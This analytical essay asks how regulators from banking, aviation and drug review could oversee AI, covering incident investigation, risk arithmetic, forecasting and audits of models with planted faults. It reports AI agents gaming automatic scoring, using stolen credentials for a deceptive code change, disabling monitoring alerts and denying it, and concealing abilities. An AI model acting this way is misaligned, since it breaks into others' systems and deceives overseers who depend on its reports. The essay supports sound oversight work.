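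Investigators can also use a timeline to find what a company failed to notice. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to realise that its own models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. A bank examiner would probably ask about that week first, because it shows how far the company's monitoring fell short.

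METR found that the agents in the attack seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could fool it. The first explanation had been that they wanted to steal the answers to their test. Many had impossible tasks, since the test's designers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be broken into in the required way. These agents looked for ways to cheat and found one another through a shared software store. An OpenAI researcher said that the company had trained agents to collaborate in some situations, but METR did not investigate whether this contributed to the attack.

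Each cause suggests a different remedy. OpenAI could close the route the agents used to get out, remove impossible tasks, stop agents from sharing a software store or change how it trains them. If it only closed the route, the other causes would remain. Air accident investigators also work backwards through causes. After the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, they examined the assumptions behind the aircraft's certification as well as the faulty sensor.

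Accident investigators also look for earlier events of the same kind, such as the United crew's narrow escape weeks before the TWA crash near Dulles. In this case, OpenAI researchers told METR that these models had tended to create unauthorised message boards since at least May. Across the four companies it assessed, METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

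METR couldn't trace the causes any further because its inquiry did not cover earlier incidents during training or the way OpenAI handled its own investigation. Toh (2026) argues in *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* that the government should examine the systemic failures. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers investigating serious incidents to be able to rerun the models, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Researchers could also retrain a model without part of its data to see whether the behaviour disappears, a test that air accident investigators can't run on a pilot.

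### Investigating without legal powers

The US National Transportation Safety Board can demand evidence and publish its own conclusions. METR, by contrast, worked on terms that OpenAI had agreed to. OpenAI set the dates the inquiry would cover and could remove non-public information from the report, although METR says the report notes any omission important to its conclusions. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000.

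METR also admits to a conflict of interest that most bank examiners don't face. It depends on good relations with AI companies, and knew that a harsh report might discourage them from inviting investigators in future. It says this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but that it stands by its conclusions. On the forum LessWrong, one reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and called for access like the safety board's. A former board investigator would know how to examine the evidence but might have little practice at negotiating for it.

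Penalties create a further difficulty because liability gives developers a reason to hide harm as well as to prevent it. At the Senate hearing, Hawley suggested a rule for AI developers: "if you break it, you pay for it". The day before, according to Liu, an advocacy group had sued OpenAI over the break-in, seeking a court order to keep the company's agents out of other people's computers. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

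Aviation eases this problem by generally waiving penalties for honest mistakes that people report promptly. An experienced enforcement official might likewise recommend a small penalty for a developer that promptly reports an agent's escape and a heavy one for a developer that conceals it. Such officials have judged before whether a company hid something or was merely slow. Overseers also need the facts before they can choose a penalty. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), METR's president stressed to the same subcommittee that policymakers need reliable information about what AI systems have actually done.

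### When an honest company doesn't know

A regulator's judgement of a company is most likely to mislead when the regulator uses it to judge the company's product. Bank examiners have some reason to trust a bank with honest and competent managers, because such managers usually know what loans they have made, but managers at an AI developer may not know what their models will do, even if they are just as honest and competent.

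In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents, during two coding tasks, had disabled alerts on a system that monitors misbehaviour. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Admits Its AI Agents Disabled Internal Safety Alerts* reports that the company had no satisfying explanation. A bank examiner would normally count such candour in a company's favour, but OpenAI was also disclosing that it didn't fully understand its own agents.

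Outside experts can be surprised too. One of METR's investigators titled her account on the blog Planned Obsolescence *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. So a regulator can't assume that a company was careless or dishonest just because its model did something nobody expected.

The weight examiners give to management makes this mistake more serious. Suppose a former bank examiner, scoring from 1 (best) to 5, gives a developer 1 for management, 3 for security, 4 for test results and 3 for its incident record. If management carries half the weight and the other three share the rest equally, the overall score is 2.2, which rounds to a satisfactory 2. If management carries 29%, the overall score is 2.7, which rounds to an unsatisfactory 3. These scores are invented, and nobody knows the right weights for AI. But an examiner who kept the usual banking weight would let good management make up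 for worrying test results.

Judging managers still helps an overseer decide whether the developer's reports are complete and whether the company will act on bad news. But the overseer has to look at the model itself for evidence about what it will do. Reporting the two judgements separately would be safer than averaging them, which would let a good impression of the managers raise the model's score.

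### A model's account of its own actions

Investigators are used to witnesses who lie or misremember, and an AI model can also give a false account of what it did. In one of the cases OpenAI disclosed in October, an agent weakened the company's monitoring and then denied it (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). During the Hugging Face attack, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to private code and gave it a harmless-sounding description.

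Some interviewing skills work badly on models. Investigators question employees separately because people who lie without first agreeing on a story tend to contradict one another. Two copies of one model may give the same false explanation without communicating, because they have the same training. Hesitation and vagueness may also be poor signs that an account is false, since a model can give a fluent explanation whether or not it is true. An investigator should check a model's account against logs that the model couldn't alter, even when the account is a confession.

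The same caution applies to AI systems that help with an investigation. METR's transcripts were often millions of words or word fragments long, so it had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the reading. Copies of the same model made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. Sol missed a large amount of data for one early chart, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. Its write-up of the malicious code change didn't make clear that the agent had been deceptive. METR noticed no deliberate lies but wasn't confident that it would have caught them. A bank examiner would hesitate to let a suspect's colleague summarise the evidence. Similarly, an AI overseer could at least use a model from a different developer and check a random sample of its work by hand.

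An investigator can put a model, unlike a human witness, back in the same situation hundreds of times, changing one detail at a time to see which change stops the behaviour. This works only if the model is still available. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI deactivated the research model behind about 95% of the agents and closed it to researchers. Restricting access to a dangerous model is sensible, but an investigator should ask the developer to keep a secure copy and allow supervised tests on it, much as air accident investigators keep the wreckage.

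## Judging rare risks and when to act

An overseer deciding whether a new model can be released must consider harm that may never happen, such as the model helping someone make a biological weapon. Accident investigators, by contrast, work backwards from harm that has already happened. The overseer has to judge how likely the harm is, how much risk is acceptable, and when to step in. Regulators in older industries have methods for all three, but many rely on long records of comparable cases, which AI lacks.

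### How other regulators handle risk

Certification engineers estimate the chance of a system failure by combining the failure rates of its parts, which manufacturers and airlines have recorded for decades. Officials also used past accident records to set the acceptable level. According to European guidance on aircraft systems, airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faulty systems caused about a tenth of them. Officials wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed one serious accident caused by faulty systems per ten million flight hours. They assumed an airliner has about a hundred possible failures that could destroy it, which gives a target for each of one in a billion flight hours.

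An estimate of risk does not settle when to act. After the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet would suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. FAA officials thought they had time for a repair, so they reminded pilots of the emergency procedure and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing changed the software. The second crash came less than five months after the first.

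Drug reviewers have a long record of known harms to draw on. Carpenter and Ezell point out that an entire branch of medicine studies the damage cancer drugs do to the heart. But reviewers have no fixed risk limit such as one in a billion, because the acceptable risk depends on the benefit. They might accept some heart damage from a drug that prolongs cancer patients' lives, but not from a hay fever tablet. If a danger appears later, the agency can add a warning, restrict who may prescribe the drug or push for its withdrawal.

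Bank supervisors estimate losses from accounts and past defaults. For large banks that use their own risk models, the international formula requires enough capital to cover a year's loan losses with 99.9% confidence. That confidence level is a choice about how much risk to accept. US law also partly determines when officials must act. Once a bank's equity falls to 2% of its assets, they generally have 90 days to close it or justify doing something else. Congress added this rule in 1991, after regulators had let many insolvent savings banks stay open during the 1980s.

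In *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, Özcan compared AI with nuclear energy, food, medicines and aviation. In those four industries, government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk, whereas AI developers have mostly governed themselves. Some laws now require developers to publish their safety frameworks, but developers still largely choose the limits in them.

Setting a limit on risk is a political choice about who bears the risk and what they get in return. A certification engineer's sense that a risk is too high comes partly from limits that governments chose for air travel, where the people at risk are mostly passengers, who benefit from the flight. That sense is a poor guide to what risk the public would accept from AI, because a catastrophe could kill people who never used it.

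### What a clean record can prove

A developer may argue that its models are safe because none has ever caused a catastrophe. Surgeons have made a similar argument about new kinds of operations that had caused no deaths or complications. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended a simple formula, often called the rule of three, for calculating the highest risk that is still plausible given such a record.

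Suppose every release of an AI model has the same chance p of causing a catastrophe, and the releases are independent. The chance that n releases all pass without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

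After 60 releases without a catastrophe, the 95% upper bound on the risk of catastrophe is 3/60, or 5% per release. This is weak reassurance, because if the risk were 5%, the chance of at least one catastrophe in the next 20 releases would be 64%.

The risk could be far lower than this bound. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the rule is pessimistic by design, and that combining several such bounds adds to the pessimism. Laplace's formula, which in effect adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, gives an estimate of 1/62, or 1.6%. But with so few releases, the imaginary cases largely determine the estimate. Sixty clean releases are too few to distinguish a risk of 1% from a risk of one in a million.

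The same arithmetic shows why engineers calculate an aircraft's risk from the risks of its parts. Demonstrating a failure rate of one in a billion hours directly would take three billion flight hours without a failure, or a thousand years for a thousand airliners each flying 3,000 hours a year. Drug reviewers use this rule too. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a particular side effect, it could still affect up to one patient in 1,000. These reviewers should be quick to see that an AI developer's clean record proves little about rare failures.

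### When each release is more capable than the last

O'Reilly's *Case Summary* lists independent events and a constant probability among the conditions the rule of three requires. Surgeons who perform the same operation on similar patients roughly meet these conditions, but AI developers try to make each model more capable than the last.

Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of a catastrophe is about 1 in 36,000 for the first release and doubles every five releases, reaching 10% by the sixtieth. The chance of getting through all 60 without a catastrophe is still about 45%, because most of the danger comes in the last ten. An analyst who applied the rule of three to 60 releases without a catastrophe would put the risk below 5%, but the next release would carry a risk of more than 11%. The risk could also fall over time if developers improved their safeguards faster than their models' dangerous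 abilities grew, and the 5% bound would then be too high.

The releases aren't independent either, because models with similar training may share an undiscovered weakness. Some releases are too recent to count as successes, because nobody has had time to misuse them.

AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025) argues that every few months a new model can make earlier risk calculations obsolete. It concludes that AI developers should learn from finance, where risks also change quickly, rather than from nuclear power, where the technology changes slowly. That may be good advice if they learn from trading floors, where a firm can lose millions in seconds, but it is less convincing for bank supervision, since examiners responded late even to rising interest rates.

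### Experts and trained forecasters

When a probability can't be calculated from records, someone has to judge it. The best-known test of such judgements is the psychologist Philip Tetlock's, published in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. Over about two decades, 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living gave him more than 80,000 probability estimates. On average, they did little better than assigning every outcome an equal chance, and worse than simple rules that extended recent trends. Specialists were no more accurate than well-informed people from other fields. Those who drew on many ideas did better than those who applied one big theory to everything, which is a reason to worry about a recruit who treats every AI company like a bank.

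Some people do forecast well. In a later tournament sponsored by a US intelligence agency, Tetlock and his colleagues called the most accurate 2% of participants "superforecasters". These forecasters answered many questions and soon learned the outcomes, so they had the feedback that regulators often lack.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares superforecasters with specialists on threats to humanity. In 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease answered 172 questions. On the 38 questions with known outcomes, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both easily beat educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did no better than rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend. The median of many forecasts was considerably more accurate than one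 person's forecast.

Both groups underestimated progress in AI. Across four measures, experts had assigned the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. Both groups overestimated progress in green technology. The table compares some of these forecasts with later ones from the institute's panel on AI, which has more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters.

| Forecast | Made in | Experts | Superforecasters | What happened |
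|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2022 | 8.6% | 2.3% | It did so in July 2025 |
| Cost of a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable power in 2024 | 2022 | $3.50 | $4.50 | $7.50 |
| AI solves, or substantially helps solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030 | 2025 | 20.4% | 20.5% | AI helped solve two in autumn 2026, but the prize body has not yet ruled |
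| Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time by the end of 2026, in hours of expert work | April–May 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |

The task-length forecast went out of date almost immediately. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April and had doubled before the survey closed.

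The Millennium Prize Problems are famous open questions in mathematics, each with a $1 million prize. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved another, the Riemann hypothesis (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The proof is 17 million lines of computer code, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof-checking programs.

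A forecast of 20% isn't wrong just because the event happened, but the forecasters also gave reasons, which can be checked. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), some sceptics argued that systems like the current ones couldn't produce the new concepts that such a proof needs, and that argument has failed. Others pointed out that the prize body waits at least two years after a solution is published before awarding the prize. In the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the superforecaster Dan Mayland explains that this rule led him to put the chance for 2027 at only 2%. He may well score highly on that question, but an overseer who took his 2% as a measure of AI's ability would have been misled, because the waiting period was what made the figure so low.

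Forecasters don't always underestimate AI progress, so an overseer can't assume that every advance will come earlier than forecast. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that pooled forecasts for 2025 were about right on benchmarks but too low on revenue. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a benchmark on which forecasters overestimated progress.

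Even a good record of short-term forecasting doesn't show who is right about catastrophe. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, compared with 0.38% for the median superforecaster. People with more accurate short-term forecasts didn't lean consistently towards either view. An AI office therefore has no tested way to tell which recruits, from any field, judge catastrophic risk best.

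### Misjudging the present

People can also misjudge what AI is doing now. In early 2025 METR ran a trial with 16 experienced software developers, randomly allowing or forbidding AI tools for each of their tasks. Economists and machine-learning experts had predicted the tools would cut the time needed by nearly 40%. Instead, tasks took 19% longer with AI (plausible range 2% to 39%). The programmer Willison pointed out that the developers, after finishing, believed AI had saved them 20% of their time.

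The finding was soon out of date. In August 2025, METR began a second trial with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first (METR, 2026). AI seemed to cut the time needed by 18% for those ten and by 4% for the newcomers, but neither result ruled out a small slowdown. METR considers the figures unreliable and thinks the true benefit is probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30–50% of participants held back tasks for the same reason.

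In a later survey by METR (2026), people thought AI made them about three times as fast. METR's staff, who knew how wrong the first group had been, gave the lowest estimates of how much value AI added to their work.

These studies measured productivity, not danger, but they suggest that impressions of AI can be unreliable. Skilled people misjudged how AI had affected work they had just done, and the tools tested in a careful experiment were soon out of date. A former drug reviewer, used to trials that stay useful for decades, could easily rely on an AI study for too long because its methods were good.

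### How fast abilities changed in 2026

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents produce work at least as good as a human professional's on real freelance projects. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2, about double the scores of the other two leading models in its comparison.

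This jump was fast, but traders on a small play-money market, Manifold's *What will be the best Remote Labor Index score*, gave a score of 40% or more by the end of 2026 about a one-in-three chance. An overseer who planned only for the most likely range, 20–30%, would have been unprepared.

The UK's AI Security Institute tests whether models can break into simulated company networks. In April 2026 a model, Claude Mythos Preview, beat the institute's small, weakly defended network for the first time. On 1 December the institute reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest network, unaided, in every completed run. Breaking in typically cost $168 with the newer model. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start.

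Both tests indicate how long an assessment of a model's abilities stays current, though neither measures the chance of a catastrophe. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose about sixteenfold in 13 months, and in the institute's network tests, models went from a first success to complete success on the hardest network in about eight months. An office that assessed models every 12 to 18 months, as bank examiners do with banks, would miss most of this progress.

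An AI office could instead review a developer whenever its models gain certain abilities, but it is hard to choose a trigger that will still work after the technology changes. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) describes how lawmakers relied on the amount of computing used to train a model. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Training scale had been a rough guide to ability, but developers then found that models could also improve by doing more computing while answering. Caputo wrote when many people thought that gains from larger training runs were ending. That debate is over, but the example still shows how a change of method can undermine a trigger. Tests of ability are a more direct trigger, provided the overseer keeps replacing the tests that models have mastered.

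### Products that nobody can recall

Regulators can reasonably approve a somewhat risky product if they can reverse the decision. The FDA approved natalizumab, a multiple sclerosis drug, in November 2004. Its makers suspended sales three months later, after patients in trials developed a rare brain infection. In 2006 the agency let the drug return with restrictions on who could prescribe and receive it. The approval had led to deaths, but officials could limit the harm and learn from it.

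A developer that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it even faster than a drug company can empty pharmacy shelves. Withdrawing the model doesn't undo what people have already done with it, such as stealing data. If the developer has published the model's weights, anyone may have a copy, and neither the developer nor a regulator can get the copies back.

A simple calculation shows how much this should affect timing. Delaying a release for further tests is worthwhile if

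p × d × (1 − r) × H > c

Here p is the chance that the model would cause a disaster if nobody stepped in, d is the chance that the extra tests would reveal the danger, and r is the chance that officials would withdraw the model before the disaster. H is the harm from the disaster, and c is the loss from the delay. Suppose the harm would be 1,000 times the loss from the delay, and the tests have a 50% chance of revealing the danger. If officials have a 90% chance of withdrawing the model in time, delay is worthwhile when p is above 2%. If the weights are public and r is zero, delay is worthwhile when p is above 0.2%.

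With these invented numbers, someone who put the risk at 1% should let the developer offer the model as an online service but not yet publish its weights. Regulators from fields where recall works may not think to delay one form of release at a much lower level of risk than another. They may also overestimate r for an online service, because an AI agent can do harm in hours and OpenAI took at least a week to realise that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face.

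The best models with public weights are some months behind the leading private ones. An alarming result from a private model is therefore also an early warning about public models, which nobody will be able to recall once their weights are released. An overseer who spends those months waiting for evidence of actual harm will lose the chance to act before the release.

### Acting without a good estimate

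Supporters of hiring experienced regulators can reply that forecasting tournaments test the wrong skill. Tournaments measure how well people estimate probabilities, but regulators usually have to decide what to do without a good estimate, and waiting for a better one is also a decision. In the calculation above, an overseer who thinks the risk is between 0.5% and 1.5% already knows enough to delay publishing the weights.

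Frances Kelsey's handling of thalidomide supports this reply. In 1960 a company asked the FDA to approve the drug, a sedative already on sale in Europe. Kelsey, the medical reviewer, repeatedly refused to accept the application as complete, despite pressure from the company. Late in 1961 doctors linked the drug to severe birth defects. Kelsey had held back approval because she recognised that the evidence of safety was too weak, without having estimated the chance of this harm.

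But Kelsey had joined the FDA only about a month before the application arrived, so regulatory experience can't explain her decision. She was already trained in medicine and pharmacology. The law also helped her by keeping the drug off the market as long as she found the application inadequate. Most AI overseers can't block a release, so the developer can go ahead while they wait for more data. A former drug reviewer may feel that asking another question is the cautious choice, but in the new job it may have the same effect as allowing the release.

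Regulators are also used to granting permission in stages. Until 1985, US rules generally kept twin-engine airliners within an hour's flight of an airport, in case an engine failed. The FAA then allowed two hours for aircraft whose engines were reliable enough, and three hours from 1988. The FAA based each extension on a growing record of flights with the same engines, but a developer may replace an AI model before the model has much of a record.

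Experience doesn't guarantee that officials will act in time. With both the 737 MAX and Silicon Valley Bank, experienced officials had evidence of a problem and thought they could deal with it gradually.

Staged permission could still be useful in AI oversight if each stage limits what a model can do, not only how many people use it. A developer might first let an agent read files, then let it change them in a sealed copy of a company's system, and only later let it act on real accounts. The overseer would need to agree on the tests for each stage beforehand and repeat them for every new model. Publishing the weights would come last, because the developer could not return to an earlier stage if something went wrong.

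## How to test and retrain a regulator's judgement for AI

An office that tests every new model could also test the people who read the results. Employers usually judge expertise by reputation. Kahneman and Klein explain that researchers who study experts at work also rely mostly on what colleagues say, because few jobs score performance as chess does. But a drug reviewer's colleagues can vouch only for the reviewer's work on drugs, so an office has to measure whether the reviewer's skills carry over to AI.

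### A test for transfer

Suppose an office collects 40 reports on AI evaluations and knows that half of them contain a serious flaw. It gives all 40 to experienced regulators, to AI specialists, and to novices who are as able as the regulators but have worked in neither field. For each report, everyone writes down the probability that it is flawed and where the flaw might be, before seeing any answers.

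If the regulators beat the novices, some of their skill has probably carried over, while a worse score would suggest negative transfer, where past experience harms performance on a new task. The specialists' scores help show whether the test is fair, because if the specialists do no better than guessing, the reports may be too hard for anyone. The regulators should also judge some cases from their old field, because otherwise a bad result might only mean that the office had picked bad regulators.

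The office can then score accuracy, agreement and calibration, which is how well people's stated probabilities match how often the events occur. To measure agreement, the office can compare different people's answers on the same report. It can also include a few reports twice, in different formats, to see whether each person gives the same answer both times.

A person who guesses will judge at least 24 of 40 reports correctly about 13% of the time, so a 40-report test can help compare groups but is too short to settle whether to hire someone. It also covers only judgements about evidence. Testing how well someone judges a company's candour, or when to act, requires separate cases.

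The organisers also need to set their judging rules in advance, or they may decide afterwards which answers to accept. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) describes a test in which an AI system looked for planted flaws in models that predict patients' outcomes. The researchers time-stamped their plan and judging rules before training any of the models, and sealed the list of flaws.

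### The Brier score

The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, measures accuracy and calibration together. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability (p) and the outcome (o), which is 1 if the report is flawed and 0 if it isn't:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

A perfect judge scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The table compares two invented judges who each get 7 of 10 reports right but differ in how sure they are.

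| | Confident judge | Cautious judge |
|---|---|---|
| Probability given to their own answer | 95% | 70% |
| Penalty for each right answer | 0.05² = 0.0025 | 0.30² = 0.09 |
| Penalty for each wrong answer | 0.95² = 0.9025 | 0.70² = 0.49 |
| Average over 7 right and 3 wrong answers | 0.2725 | 0.21 |

The confident judge does worse than someone who answers 50% every time. If a judge always gives the same probability c to their own answer, and is right a fraction a of the time, the score splits into two parts:

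Brier score = (c − a)² + a(1 − a)

The first part is the penalty for poor calibration, which is 0.0625 for the confident judge and 0 for the cautious one. The second part is 0.21 for both, because they are equally good at telling flawed reports from sound ones. Practice at stating probabilities could remove the confident judge's calibration penalty. Either judge would have to learn better cues to get below 0.21.

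### Where the known answers come from

The office can build test cases from past incidents if it withholds the outcome. It might show candidates a developer's monitoring records up to a certain day and ask whether an agent was already misbehaving. It would also need to include records from uneventful weeks, or candidates would soon learn to always answer yes. Famous incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face are of little use, since most candidates will remember what happened.

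Nobody can look up the answer to a short-term forecast, such as whether outside testers will defeat a safeguard within a month, but the drawback is having to wait for the result.

Researchers can also deliberately build a fault into a model and ask people who don't know about it to investigate. These exercises give quick answers and provide most of the existing evidence, but none of those described here was designed to test regulators.

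### Audits of models with planted faults

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave four teams a model they had trained to pursue a hidden objective. Three teams found it. The team that failed was the only one without access to the model's weights and training data. This is a reason to give everyone in a transfer test the same access, although one failure can't prove that access made the difference.

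Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* points out that people can't repeat an exercise once they know the answer. Each run of an AI agent starts afresh, so agents can repeat it. Anthropic's agent solved the same exercise in 13% of attempts, or 42% when the researchers pooled the findings of many agents.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides more test cases, with 56 models that each have one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring one country's interests. An AI investigator had ten guesses per run to identify the behaviour. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only converse with the model, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. Some tools made it do worse, partly because it followed false leads, so an office shouldn't assume that new software will help a former bank examiner. The models are public, so a recruit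 may already know the answers.

Human results have varied widely. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team tried to identify which of five models were concealing their abilities. After a combined 160 hours of work, the team had classified only one model correctly. It had missed one of the two that were concealing their abilities and wrongly accused all three that were not. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, it classified two of the five correctly.

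By contrast, in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report that one researcher classified all five models correctly within two hours. The researcher put the chance of sabotage above 97% for the three faulty models and below 50% for the two harmless ones. An automated auditor had prepared the material, but its overall report and scores identified only one of the three faulty models. Those models did not try to hide what they were doing, which probably explains much of the contrast with the earlier exercise. A recruit's success rate is therefore hard to interpret without results from specialists and novices on the same cases.

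### An exercise close to a regulator's work

Regulators spend more time checking a company's research than questioning a product directly. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar kind of checking. A researcher completed 22 AI safety projects, 10 honestly and 12 with deliberate distortions. 25 auditors carried out 104 audits, each with up to 90 minutes of active work. They could read the final report, code and logs, get help from AI systems and run experiments. They recorded their confidence before learning whether the project was honest.

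The auditors rated a sabotaged project as more suspicious than an honest one about 59% of the time (uncertainty range 37% to 77%), compared with 50% for guessing. Their average Brier score was 0.264, slightly worse than if they had answered 50% every time. They fully identified only 17% of the distortions they could have found.

The auditors knew that half the projects in the exercise were sabotaged, but real sabotage may be much rarer. Shenoy and colleagues calculate that if 1% of projects were sabotaged and the auditors performed the same way, only 1.6% of their accusations would be right. An AI office should therefore report false alarms separately from faults caught, because a former enforcement official might catch more faults just by suspecting everyone.

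The auditors learned the answer after each audit, but their later audits weren't clearly better. Among the 15 who described their background, experience in machine learning wasn't clearly linked to success. Few people completed many audits, so practice or experience may still help. But an office can't assume that ten practice cases will retrain a regulator, or that its AI specialists are good at this task.

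### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

Planting a fault in a model doesn't guarantee that the model will show it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports a check of 13 models from AuditBench. Only seven showed their documented behaviour in more than half of the situations meant to bring it out, and clearly more often than an ordinary model did. An examiner who found nothing wrong with one of the other six might have been right, so the office should confirm that each test model shows its planted fault before scoring anyone on it.

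Planted faults can be unrealistically easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) finds that training a model on one narrow subject leaves strong traces in its internal activity, even when it processes unrelated text. An AI investigator that could see the traces was more than twice as good at identifying the subject as one that could only chat with the models. Mixing in unrelated training data removed most of the traces.

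Planting a fault can also damage the rest of the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined published models with planted faults and found that some had become noticeably worse at ordinary conversation. One tool for reading a model's internal activity worked better on the less damaged models, so the damage may make some faults harder to find. Nobody knows whether natural faults are easier or harder to find than planted ones overall.

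These problems matter less when comparing groups of people than when estimating how many real faults an office would catch, because regulators and novices can be given the same artificial cases. The comparison could still mislead if the artificiality helps one group more, for example if specialists can recognise a clumsily altered model. An office could reduce this risk by using several kinds of planted fault and adding real incidents.

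### Comparing cases to improve transfer

Most of Gick and Holyoak's students didn't notice that a story they had read could help with a new problem. Comparing two cases during training can make such connections more likely. In *Analogical Encoding Facilitates Knowledge Transfer in Negotiation*, Loewenstein, Thompson and Gentner (1999) gave business students two cases that used the same negotiating strategy. Students who drew an analogy between the cases were nearly three times as likely to use the strategy in their own negotiations as those who received the same cases separately.

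In *Analogical Learning in Negotiation Teams* (2003), comparing two cases also helped teams, while teams that studied the cases separately did no better than teams with no training. In *Avoiding missed opportunities in managerial life*, management students who compared two cases were again nearly three times as likely to use the principle as those who wrote advice for the people in each case. The quality of the advice didn't predict what students did later, so a recruit who writes a sensible commentary on an AI case may still fail to use the lesson.

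People may need guidance on what to compare. Gentner, Loewenstein and Thompson (2003), in *Learning and Transfer*, found that more help with the comparison led to more transfer in a face-to-face negotiation. A trainer could show a certification engineer Boeing's simulator tests, which left out the other alarms, alongside an AI evaluation that left out tools available to real users. The trainer would ask what the tests had in common, then hand over a third report without saying it was related.

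This exercise would cost little, but the evidence comes from students learning to negotiate. Regulators with ingrained habits may respond differently, as the most experienced tax practitioners did: extra cases made them transfer less. To teach an engineer unfamiliar cues, an office could copy the researchers who, as Kahneman and Klein report, interviewed nurses about infections in newborn babies and turned the cues into a course for new nurses. The office would need to test AI specialists' cues first, since it is uncertain how accurate those cues are.

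### Training in probability

The most thorough studies of forecasting training come from the intelligence agency tournament that produced the superforecasters. In *Developing Expert Political Judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) compared people who took a course of less than an hour with people who didn't. The course taught people to start from how often similar events happen, average several estimates and watch for common biases. Over four years, it improved accuracy by 6–11%.

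The participants were volunteers forecasting world politics, and most questions had an answer within months. An AI office could reproduce those conditions by asking its staff to make short-term forecasts and sending them their Brier scores.

Trained regulators still need to do calculations. Kahneman and Klein describe an early experiment in which statisticians and research methodologists, including two textbook authors, made poor intuitive choices about how many cases a study needed. Even after years of reading trials, a drug reviewer should still calculate how much 50 failed attempts can prove.

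### Weighting experts by performance

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a way to combine experts' estimates that gives more weight to experts who do better on test questions. For each question, an expert gives a low value, a middle value and a high value. The true answer should fall below the low value 5% of the time, below the middle value half the time, and above the high value 5% of the time.

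On 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert should see about one answer below the low value, nine in each of the two middle ranges and one above the high value. An expert who has eight answers fall outside their ranges is badly overconfident. Cooke's method multiplies a calibration score by an informativeness score, which is higher for narrower ranges. The product determines how much the expert's estimates count on the questions that nobody can answer yet. Experts with very poor calibration may get no weight.

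*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) tested the method on 33 studies by setting aside some of the test questions. Weighting experts by performance beat weighting them equally in 26 of the 33. Regulators have used the method, for instance to study the consequences of nuclear accidents, but the experts scored were mainly scientists and engineers estimating quantities in their own fields.

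An office overseeing AI could ask its staff to predict how often a model will complete a task after testers spend another week improving its instructions, or how many days a safeguard will withstand attack. A former examiner who predicted well would get more say on similar questions. This method is less helpful for judging the risk of extinction or mass casualties, because no test questions closely resemble them.

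### Premortems

In a premortem, a technique that Gary Klein developed, a team imagines that its plan has already failed and each member writes down why. Before approving a model's release, an AI office could imagine that, six months after the release, the model has caused a disaster. Junior staff may find it easier to raise a doubt when everyone has to raise one.

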